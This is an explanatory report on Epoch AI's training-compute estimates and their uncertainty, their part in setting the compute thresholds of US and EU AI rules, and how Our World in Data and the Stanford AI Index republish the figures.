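# Epoch AI's influence on AI policy, media coverage and trend reporting

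## What Epoch AI is and how it makes its estimates

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation based in San Francisco that collects data on AI models and on the chips, data centres and money behind them. Its public database covers more than 3,700 models, from the 1950s to today. For each model, Epoch tries to record who built it, when, how large it is and how much computation was used to train it. Developers often don't disclose the amount of computation, so many of the figures that newspapers, think tanks and governments quote are Epoch's own estimates.

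### From volunteers to an institute

Henshall's (2024) profile for Time magazine, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, traces the project back to the pandemic. Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. In their spare time, Sevilla and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, began going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data each important model had used. Sevilla then paused the PhD and called for volunteers. In early 2022 the group published its findings as *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which was received well enough that Sevilla sought philanthropic funding. The volunteers formed an organisation at a retreat in April 2022 and chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates the volunteer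 group to 2021, which is probably why a few of Epoch's pages give that year as the founding date.

Epoch worked for its first years under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds a young project's money and handles its legal paperwork. It left that arrangement in early 2025 and became an independent charity with its own four-person board, which included Sevilla, according to its 2025 impact report (Epoch AI, 2026). By then it had 21 full-time staff, up from 13 in mid-2024. It raised $10.3 million in 2025 from donors and clients, some of them AI companies, and spent $5 million.

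Epoch takes no position on AI policy, and its website says it does not lobby or advocate for specific policies. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the example that Epoch might publish an estimate of how many developers a compute threshold would cover, and point out that keeping the number small means raising the threshold, but would not recommend a threshold. Sevilla explains in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that staff may still voice their own opinions.

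The line between research and policy recommendation is a little less clear in practice than on paper. In *Please Report Your Compute*, which introduces an opinion piece in a computing journal, Epoch AI asked machine learning researchers to publish their compute use consistently. This was a request for a new norm rather than a policy recommendation, but one of its arguments was that reporting would provide "a tangible lever" for regulation.

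### What the number counts

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. FLOP/s, by contrast, is the number of steps a chip can perform each second. Leading models now need so many steps that the totals are written as powers of ten. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest training run in its summary of its findings.

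Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, sets a few conventions for every entry. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations, to match how chip makers state performance. There is no adjustment for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. The total includes the operations used to train any base model the developer started from.

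Training compute, as Epoch AI uses the term, covers only the final training run and leaves out experiments, so it is a poor guide to how much computing power a developer used for research. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but added that the total compute for developing GPT-5 was likely higher once experiments were included. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), a review of its own work, reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

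### Five routes to a figure

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart page built on Epoch's data, describes five ways a compute figure can enter the database. The examples below come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Route | What Epoch works from | Example | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | The developer's own figure | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
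| Counting operations | Model size and amount of training data | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware | Chips, training time and utilisation | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost | Training budget and the price of chip time | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Benchmarks | Scores on standard tests | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI gives Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o the same training compute estimate. It calculated the Llama figure from the model's size and training data, and inferred the GPT-4o figure from the model's test results. A chart without labels would not show this difference in method.

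Counting operations is the method Epoch prefers. For the common type of language model the formula is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. Take Meta's Llama 2-70B, the example in Epoch AI's *Records*: 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, each seen once, give 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for any given token, Epoch counts the active parts alone. If the developer went through the data several times, it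 multiplies by the number of passes.

The hardware route starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. Large runs typically reach only 30% to 50% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta disclosed that training Llama 2-70B took about 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which have a top speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 1.72 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.4 comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, within about a tenth of the answer from counting.

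*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an older Epoch AI article on its methods, also found close agreement between the two calculations. For a handful of models, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but weaker evidence about the models people argue over, because the comparison is only possible when a developer has disclosed enough for both calculations.

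Epoch AI relies more on assumptions when developers disclose less. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took roughly 2,500 days of time on a V100 chip, but did not name the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, reasoning that a large company would have used the faster option, and 30% utilisation. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP; at 50% utilisation it would have been 1.35 × 10²². Grok 4 was harder to estimate. Epoch AI put its training at 246 million hours on H100 chips, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up since. It used those hours to derive 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, $490 million in cost and about 750 million litres of water, so all three figures are subject to the uncertainty of the original guess. Epoch AI opens the page with these totals and cautions only near the end that xAI's statements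 are "often vague" and the uncertainty significant.

Epoch can also use the cost of training to estimate the chip time for the same hardware formula. For Mistral Large, it estimated chip time from the known training cost and the prices of the cloud company Scaleway.

Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores only as a last resort. For each test, it plots the scores of models whose compute it knows against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a typical model would have needed to match the score of a model whose compute is unknown. The final estimate is the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch hid the true figures for several models and tried to recover them. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3-405B was reasonably close, at 2.6 × 10²⁵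 FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵, but the one for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

Because training methods improve, a newer model can reach a given score with less compute, and the curve will then overestimate how much it used. For that reason Epoch declined to give a benchmark-based estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, which gain part of their performance from extra computation while answering. Epoch tells users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects test scores, since including them would make the study circular.

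Often no route works. Of 3,731 models in the database, 1,429 have a training compute figure, or 38%.

### How sure Epoch is

Epoch gives its records confidence labels, which it has defined as 90% intervals since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The true value should fall inside the stated range nine times in ten. The ranges are wider than a casual reader might expect from the word "confident".

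| Label | 90% interval | Range around an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | within 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | within 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch labels a model Confident when its developer reports the values directly, or reports enough for Epoch to calculate them without guessing. A technical paper that describes 30,000 H100 chips running for 45 days would be enough. Epoch also uses the label when utilisation is the only unknown, because its plausible range is narrow.

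The "Likely" label covers estimates that use sound methods but less reliable inputs, which might be a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, or the size of a data centre that Epoch tracks. The documentation's example is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported a week of training on a single V100 but not the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, and those details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

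Epoch labels an estimate "speculative" when it is a best guess from evidence that Epoch finds informative but does not trust, such as the known compute of models with similar abilities. GPT-4 is the standard example, because Epoch estimated its hardware and training time from secondhand reporting. Epoch puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but if the label is taken literally, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. That range extends far above and below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

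Epoch AI gives each model a single confidence label for its compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on whichever is least certain. That is usually compute, but a reader cannot tell from the label alone. The labels also differ between pages. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative", and it rates GPT-4 as low-precision, one step above the bottom grade, while the documentation gives GPT-4 the bottom grade. On its interactive chart, Epoch puts a small question mark beside Speculative models to warn users against reading them as precise. Anyone who downloads the numbers and draws a new chart has to add that warning themselves.

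### Which models count as notable

Epoch marks 1,128 of its models as notable, and that subset feeds many of the charts that others republish. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires a model to meet only one of six criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly active users;
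- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance;
- equivalent notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

Citations and users can be counted if the data exist. The cost test requires knowing a model's cost, and Epoch has a cost estimate for only 225 models.

The other three require judgement. For state-of-the-art performance, Epoch defines a "recognised" benchmark as one with a hundred citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a reputable peer-reviewed publication. Staff can make exceptions when other evidence convinces them, as they did for GraphCast, a weather model whose developers compared it with rivals on a weather database rather than a standalone benchmark. Historical significance is based on textbooks, reviews and the citations of later models. Staff discretion is deliberately open-ended and can cover, for example,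 a model that offers unusually good value for money on an important task.

The criteria have also changed, and Epoch's public data page still gives the citation threshold as 1,000. Epoch considers its coverage most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, sparse before 2010 and probably worse in specialised fields such as audio. Prominent models are usually added within days of release, while lesser ones sometimes take months. Counts of notable models by country or year therefore partly reflect what Epoch's staff noticed and thought important, though none of this is unreasonable for a curated list.

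### Why the figures travel

Epoch publishes its data under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone may copy, adapt and republish it for any purpose as long as they give credit. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers the whole database without a subscription, as a spreadsheet file that is updated daily. It also provides a ready-made citation and a few lines of code that load the data into an analysis program.

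Epoch publishes Data Insights, short pieces built around one chart and one takeaway, for people who won't look through a spreadsheet. It describes them as "accessible and citable sources", so they are meant to be quoted. It published 38 in 2025. Their titles tend to state a complete finding, including the number, such as "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" from October 2026. A reporter can quote such a title without reading the assumptions behind it.

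Epoch AI offers journalists data, context and on-record comment through its *For press* page, and aims to answer "within a few hours". The page also provides a paragraph for describing the organisation in print, which includes the statement that Epoch does not advocate for any specific policy position.

By its own count, Epoch received 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, twice the 2024 number, and had 987,000 active website users, 4.3 times the 2024 number. It also counted 6,700 separate web domains linking to its site. Epoch published these figures in an impact report in which it also asks for $3 million in donations and does not define "notable mention".

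## Training compute becomes a measure used in law, 2022 to 2026

Epoch's founders published their first dataset as a study of trends and did not propose regulation. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) collected training compute figures for 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952, and measured how fast training compute had grown. Within two years, the United States and the European Union had both chosen training compute as a test of which AI models to regulate. There is good evidence of a connection between Epoch's data and these rules, but it is weaker than the claim, sometimes made, that the data determined the legal thresholds.

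### What the 2022 paper measured

The best-known figure at the time came from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI, who had found in 2018, using data on 15 systems, that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues used data on far more systems and found slower growth, which they split into three trends.

| Trend | Models | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
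| All models, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Compute that doubles every six months grows 256-fold over four years, while compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 18,000-fold. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser had already used the 3.4-month figure in policy research in 2022 to project future training costs, and concluded that the growth was unsustainable.

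The six-month result was fairly robust, since it hardly changed when Sevilla and colleagues started the deep learning era in 2012 instead of 2010. The large-scale trend was less certain, because it came from 16 models that they had picked by intuition and only afterwards justified with a statistical test. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and other models, and that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Later data suggest that it was noise, or at least that it didn't last. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled roughly every five months. The trend for the largest models is more relevant to regulation, because thresholds are meant to cover those models.

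### From a trend to a way of governing

Compute-centric framing is the view that computing power is the best single means of tracking, forecasting and governing AI. It predates Epoch: OpenAI's analysis dates from 2018, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) credits Tim Hwang with an early account, also from 2018, of why compute matters for governance. Epoch contributed a larger public dataset and kept it up to date.

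Some of the same people worked on the data and on the case for governance. Lennart Heim, the second author of the 2022 paper, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, and was one of the 2024 paper's eight primary authors. In the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues thank Girish Sastry, Haydn Belfield, Markus Anderljung and Robert Trager, who are all among the 2024 paper's 19 authors. They also list a 2019 addendum to OpenAI's analysis, which Sastry co-wrote, among the work they built on.

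In their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why compute suits governance. AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more compute, and compute is practical to monitor and control. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. A supplier can refuse to provide chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use these features to see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources and enforce rules.

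Epoch's data support the first reason. Sastry and colleagues cite Epoch's finding that the compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies spending more on chips. A high threshold can therefore single out a few rich developers.

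Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter". A regulator can't examine every model, so it needs an easy way to decide which ones to examine, preferably before release. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but they are harder to run and come later. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute also tracks cost, a threshold spares small developers. Under their proposal, a model that exceeds the threshold must be reported and tested, and the test results, rather than the compute figure, generally determine which safety measures it needs.

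Heim and Koessler also recommend measuring training compute by counting operations, as set out in Epoch's earlier article on estimation methods. This is a documented case of Epoch's work shaping advice to regulators. Heim and Koessler add that the exact details of the method are not critical, because training compute is growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold error amounts to some 20 months of growth. An error that large could put a model on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold, even if it may not matter much for a forecast.

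### The thresholds and where they stand

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government when they trained or planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share the results of safety tests and describe how they protected the model from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

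The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

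In January 2025 the Commerce Department used 10²⁶ again in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. California adopted the same number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as did New York in its RAISE Act.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
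| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force; duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

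Both of these federal thresholds are no longer in force, but 10²⁶ remains in state law. By Epoch's estimates, the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the executive order ended. So by Epoch's data, no model released while the order was in force had crossed its main threshold.

### Did Epoch's data set the numbers?

The executive order and the AI Act give their thresholds without naming Epoch or any other source for them. Only a drafting record or an official's account could show that someone took the figures from Epoch's data. Without that evidence, the claim that they came from Epoch is a reasonable guess.

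The circumstantial evidence of Epoch's influence is stronger for the European threshold than for the American one. After negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold would capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so officials must have relied on an outside estimate or private information. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have put GPT-4 just above the threshold, but Epoch had worked from secondhand reporting that officials could also have read. The American threshold was higher than the training compute of any publicly known model, which the White House could have learned from Epoch's charts or by asking the developers.

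The documented uses of Epoch's data came after the executive order. In February 2024, four months after the order, Sastry and colleagues cited Epoch for the statement that no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. For the biological threshold, which one model appeared to have passed, they cited a paper co-written by Tamay Besiroglu, another author of the 2022 trends study. Heim and Koessler drew the American and European thresholds on a chart of training compute over time. Epoch's data therefore helped people see which models a threshold would cover once it had been set. The shared authors make it plausible that the data also mattered earlier, by making training compute look like something a law could use, but they don't show who persuaded whom.

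### Counting the models above the line

If Epoch estimates a model's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the figure "likely", meaning within ten times, the true value could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶. The bottom of that range is one-fifth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and the top is twice the American threshold of 10²⁶. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has about a 69% chance of being above the EU threshold and about a 13% chance of being above the American one. An estimate of twice the EU threshold is therefore only moderately good evidence that a model has crossed it.

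This uncertainty affects outsiders more than it affects the law. The developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long, and the AI Act makes the developer responsible for notifying the Commission. Outsiders need estimates to check whether a developer should have notified the Commission, or to work out how many models a rule covers.

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 as high-precision. Eight had no compute figure, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Of the 25 with a figure, 14 were within a factor of three of the threshold, and only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceeded it by more than a factor of ten.

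Epoch's decision to list Inflection-2.5 depended on a single judgement. The model's developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and below the EU threshold. Epoch listed the model because it reasoned that Inflection-2.5 must have used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, Inflection-2, whose developer had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The inference is sensible, but it uses the reported figure for Inflection-2 to override a calculation based on an estimate for GPT-4.

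Forecasts of future counts are subject to this uncertainty and add more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then samples future models, assuming that their sizes will be distributed below the largest much as they have been since 2010. The median projection was about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median was 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

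The projections rely partly on judgement. Epoch checked its scenarios against forecasts by 13 of its own staff, and lowered its investment assumptions after finding that they implied an unreasonable demand for electricity. The projections also leave out AI models that Epoch doesn't consider notable, which makes little difference near the frontier but a large one at lower compute thresholds. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were likely above 10²³ FLOP, and considered only 156 of them notable.

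*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP (both 90% intervals). It also forecasts that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

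In both forecasts, more models exceed a fixed threshold each year. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either deal with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. As usual, it did not recommend either option.

### Objections to the measure

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that compute thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, held that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, which would leave a fixed threshold with no stable connection to risk. Better data and training methods let small new models outperform much larger old ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

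Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, but thought it was good enough for a filter that only decides who gets a closer look. They also expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and capabilities gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. For any given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a less capable model.

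This reply works better for harmless models that cross the threshold than for dangerous models that stay below it. Testing can clear a harmless model with some wasted effort, but the threshold does not trigger testing for a dangerous model below it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and point to other rules that partly cover such cases. The Commission's power to designate smaller models also helps, but someone has to notice the model first.

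Toby Ord (2025) raised a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Inference is the computation a model does when it answers a question, and developers have found that models often perform better when they use more of it. Ord argued that if much of the progress comes from inference after release, it could undermine governance based on training thresholds, because a model's abilities would depend on how much inference its users run as well as on how it was trained. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. One of their two sources was co-written by Pablo Villalobos, who had started the original dataset with Sevilla. With a tenfold gain, which is within that range, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with 8 × 10²⁵.

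Ord's argument is less clear-cut when developers use the extra inference inside training, for example to generate solutions that a model then learns from. Whether this compute counts toward a threshold depends on the law. The AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total, and California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the main training run, noting that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they considered typical. They wrote before reasoning models became common, and their argument is weaker now that developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

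The dispute in 2026 was over whether the European threshold was out of date. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. The threshold reflected the technology of 2023, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Companies also have an interest in stable rules.

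It isn't clear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient training makes a model at any given compute level more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But efficiency and cheaper chips also bring smaller developers above the threshold, and regulators may learn that models of that size pose little risk. Both are reasons to raise it. Counts like Epoch's and Kumar and Manning's are good evidence about the workload a threshold creates, but they don't measure how dangerous the models are.

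### Measuring chips beyond FLOP

In November 2026 Epoch itself moved away from raw operations in one area, measuring the capacity of chips to run models. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explained the change in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, saying that improvements in inference can be much larger than a chip's raw speed suggests.

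Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that Nvidia's GB300 chip has about 25 times the inference capacity of the older H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long, multi-step tasks. The GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Nine days after publishing the index, Epoch applied it to the world's supply of chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for ordinary compute capacity.

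The index measures hardware, so it doesn't affect the European and state thresholds, which are based on the FLOP used to train a model. It matters more for rules about computing clusters. Executive Order 14110, for example, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Nexithon Technologies notes that Epoch gives each of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300, about 1.9 times as much inference capacity when they are linked in groups of 72 instead of eight. A limit on operations per second would miss most of that difference. However, a regulator can find a chip's speed on its specification sheet, while Epoch's index depends on a model of what the chips will be used for.

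## Our World in Data and the Stanford AI Index, 2023 to 2026

Two publishers have brought Epoch's figures to a general audience. Our World in Data, a nonprofit website of charts on global problems, republishes them for individual AI models. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), mostly adds them up by year and country. Our World in Data has become more open about how uncertain the estimates are. The AI Index's totals depend on when Stanford copied Epoch's database.

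### From the database to a chart

Charlie Giattino, Edouard Mathieu, Veronika Samborska and Max Roser published Our World in Data's collection of charts on artificial intelligence in 2023. The collection includes *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. For the July 2024 version of that chart, staff divided Epoch's figures by 10¹⁵ to convert them from FLOP to petaFLOP, which they considered easier to read. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, became 21 billion petaFLOP.

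The chart's credit line was "Epoch (2024) – with major processing by Our World in Data". The processing notes describe only the change of units, though a reader might take "major processing" to mean that someone had checked the estimates. The explanatory text defined a FLOP at some length but did not indicate how uncertain the figures were.

By September 2025, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) had a caveat under its title that the figures were estimates from the AI literature, "albeit with some uncertainty". The caveat didn't distinguish Epoch's Confident estimates from its Speculative ones, and neither did the chart's colours, which showed each model's field.

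Our World in Data has since redesigned the chart. In the version it archived on December 2, 2026, the colours show whether the developer reported a model's training compute or Epoch estimated it. The text below the chart gives Epoch's confidence labels with their 90% intervals. This is a large improvement, but the two colours don't show how good an estimate is. Figures that Epoch calculated from a model's published size and training data have the same colour as speculative guesses, as do the few models for which Epoch hasn't yet recorded a method.

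The page also gives November 26, 2026 as the date when staff retrieved the data, but its "last updated" date is still March 12, 2025, the same as a year earlier.

Anyone can reuse the chart if they credit the source. Our World in Data offers the data as a spreadsheet file, with a description and a README, and through web links that a program can read. Where space is short, such as in another chart, it suggests the credit "Epoch AI (2026) – with major processing by Our World in Data". A newspaper can follow this advice without telling its readers which figures are estimates.

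### What the AI Index takes from Epoch

Stanford HAI released the ninth edition of the AI Index on April 13, 2026. At least 20 charts in its first chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), list Epoch as their source, including 14 of the 17 in the section on notable models and all four in the section on computing infrastructure. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch contributed to the chapter.

The AI Index relies on Epoch most when companies disclose little about their models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. It can still report that training compute has kept rising because outsiders can estimate compute, and its charts use Epoch's estimates. A footnote describes Epoch's methods but doesn't give the confidence intervals. The chapter warns that its comparison of American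 and Chinese training compute "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because American developers have not reported their figures.

The chapter's figures for chips and electricity are also estimates. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch infers the number of chips from revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. Its data for Nvidia and Google start in 2022 and for the other makers in 2024, so part of the total's growth comes from adding those makers to the data.

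The estimate of power capacity starts with the rated power of the chips sold, which totals 11.8 gigawatts. Multiplying this by about 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment gives 29.6 gigawatts; a multiplier of 2 would give about 24. Stanford HAI explains these steps in the body of the chapter and cautions that the chip estimates show broad trends rather than exact counts. In the highlights at the front, it reports only that capacity "rose to 29.6 GW", close to New York state's peak demand.

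At least one error in the chapter comes from misdescribing a chart, not from uncertain estimates. Stanford HAI writes that 84 notable models were "trained in 2025" on A100-class chips, but the accompanying chart shows that 84 is the running total since 2017. The chart also shows 69 models for the older V100 and 28 for the H100. The three figures add up to 181, far more than the 95 notable models that the chapter counts for the whole of 2025.

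The country counts get the most attention. Stanford HAI introduces them with a warning that Epoch selects the models by hand and that its list is "not a census of all AI models". Two pages earlier, in the chapter's highlights, Stanford HAI states without this warning that the United States "produced 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30". These figures count only the 2025 models that Epoch had found, judged notable and linked to each country by February 12, 2026, the date of Stanford's snapshot.

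### A decline that later data reversed

According to the chapter, AI developers released 95 notable models in 2025, down from 98 in 2024. Stanford's later data contradict this decline, and the history of the 2024 total shows why the comparison was unreliable from the start.

The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported the 2024 counts as they stood in the previous edition. Its article *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model* (2025) lists 40 models for the United States, 15 for China, three for France, and one each for Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. These counts add up to 62, but the number of models may have been slightly different, because a model with authors in two countries counts once for each, and the newspaper may not have listed every country.

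| Version of the AI Index | Date of Epoch snapshot | Models from 2024 | Models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 edition | Not given | About 62 | Not covered |
| 2026 edition, original | February 12, 2026 | 98 | 95 |
| 2026 edition, revised | April 22, 2026 | 98 | 102 |

The total for 2024 grew by more than half between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Stanford HAI explains in a footnote that Epoch keeps adding both new and older models, so totals may not match those in the previous year's report. Some of the increase may also come from changes in Epoch's notability criteria, but the totals don't show how much.

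By the February snapshot, Epoch had had more than 13 months since the end of 2024 to add that year's models, but only six weeks since the end of 2025. Because Epoch can take months to add lesser models, the 2025 total was almost certainly incomplete. Four more 2025 models would have turned the decline into an increase.

Epoch's database gained seven notable models in the next ten weeks. Stanford HAI's revised *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 102 for 2025 and an unchanged 98 for 2024. The original and revised versions describe Epoch's criteria in the same words, so there is no sign that a rule change caused the increase. But Stanford HAI did not update the text, so the overview still says that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, and the section on countries that releases fell "across all major geographic areas".

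The data don't yet support a claim that releases rose or fell in 2025. Comparing each year's total as it stood in the first AI Index to cover it, about 62 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, gives an increase of around half. That comparison allows a similar amount of time for counting each year's models, but it also includes the effect of any changes in Epoch's criteria and in how thoroughly its staff searched. The chart in the revised report shows a larger drop one year earlier, from 119 models in 2023 to 98 in 2024.

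The country counts changed more than the total. The United States went from 50 models to 59, China from 30 to 35 and South Korea from five to eight. Including places with one model each, the country counts on the chart add up to 89 in the original and 107 in the revised version, an increase of 18 from only seven extra models. Joint projects may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably because Epoch filled in missing countries for models already on its list. Some of the nine extra American models were therefore probably on the original list without a country.

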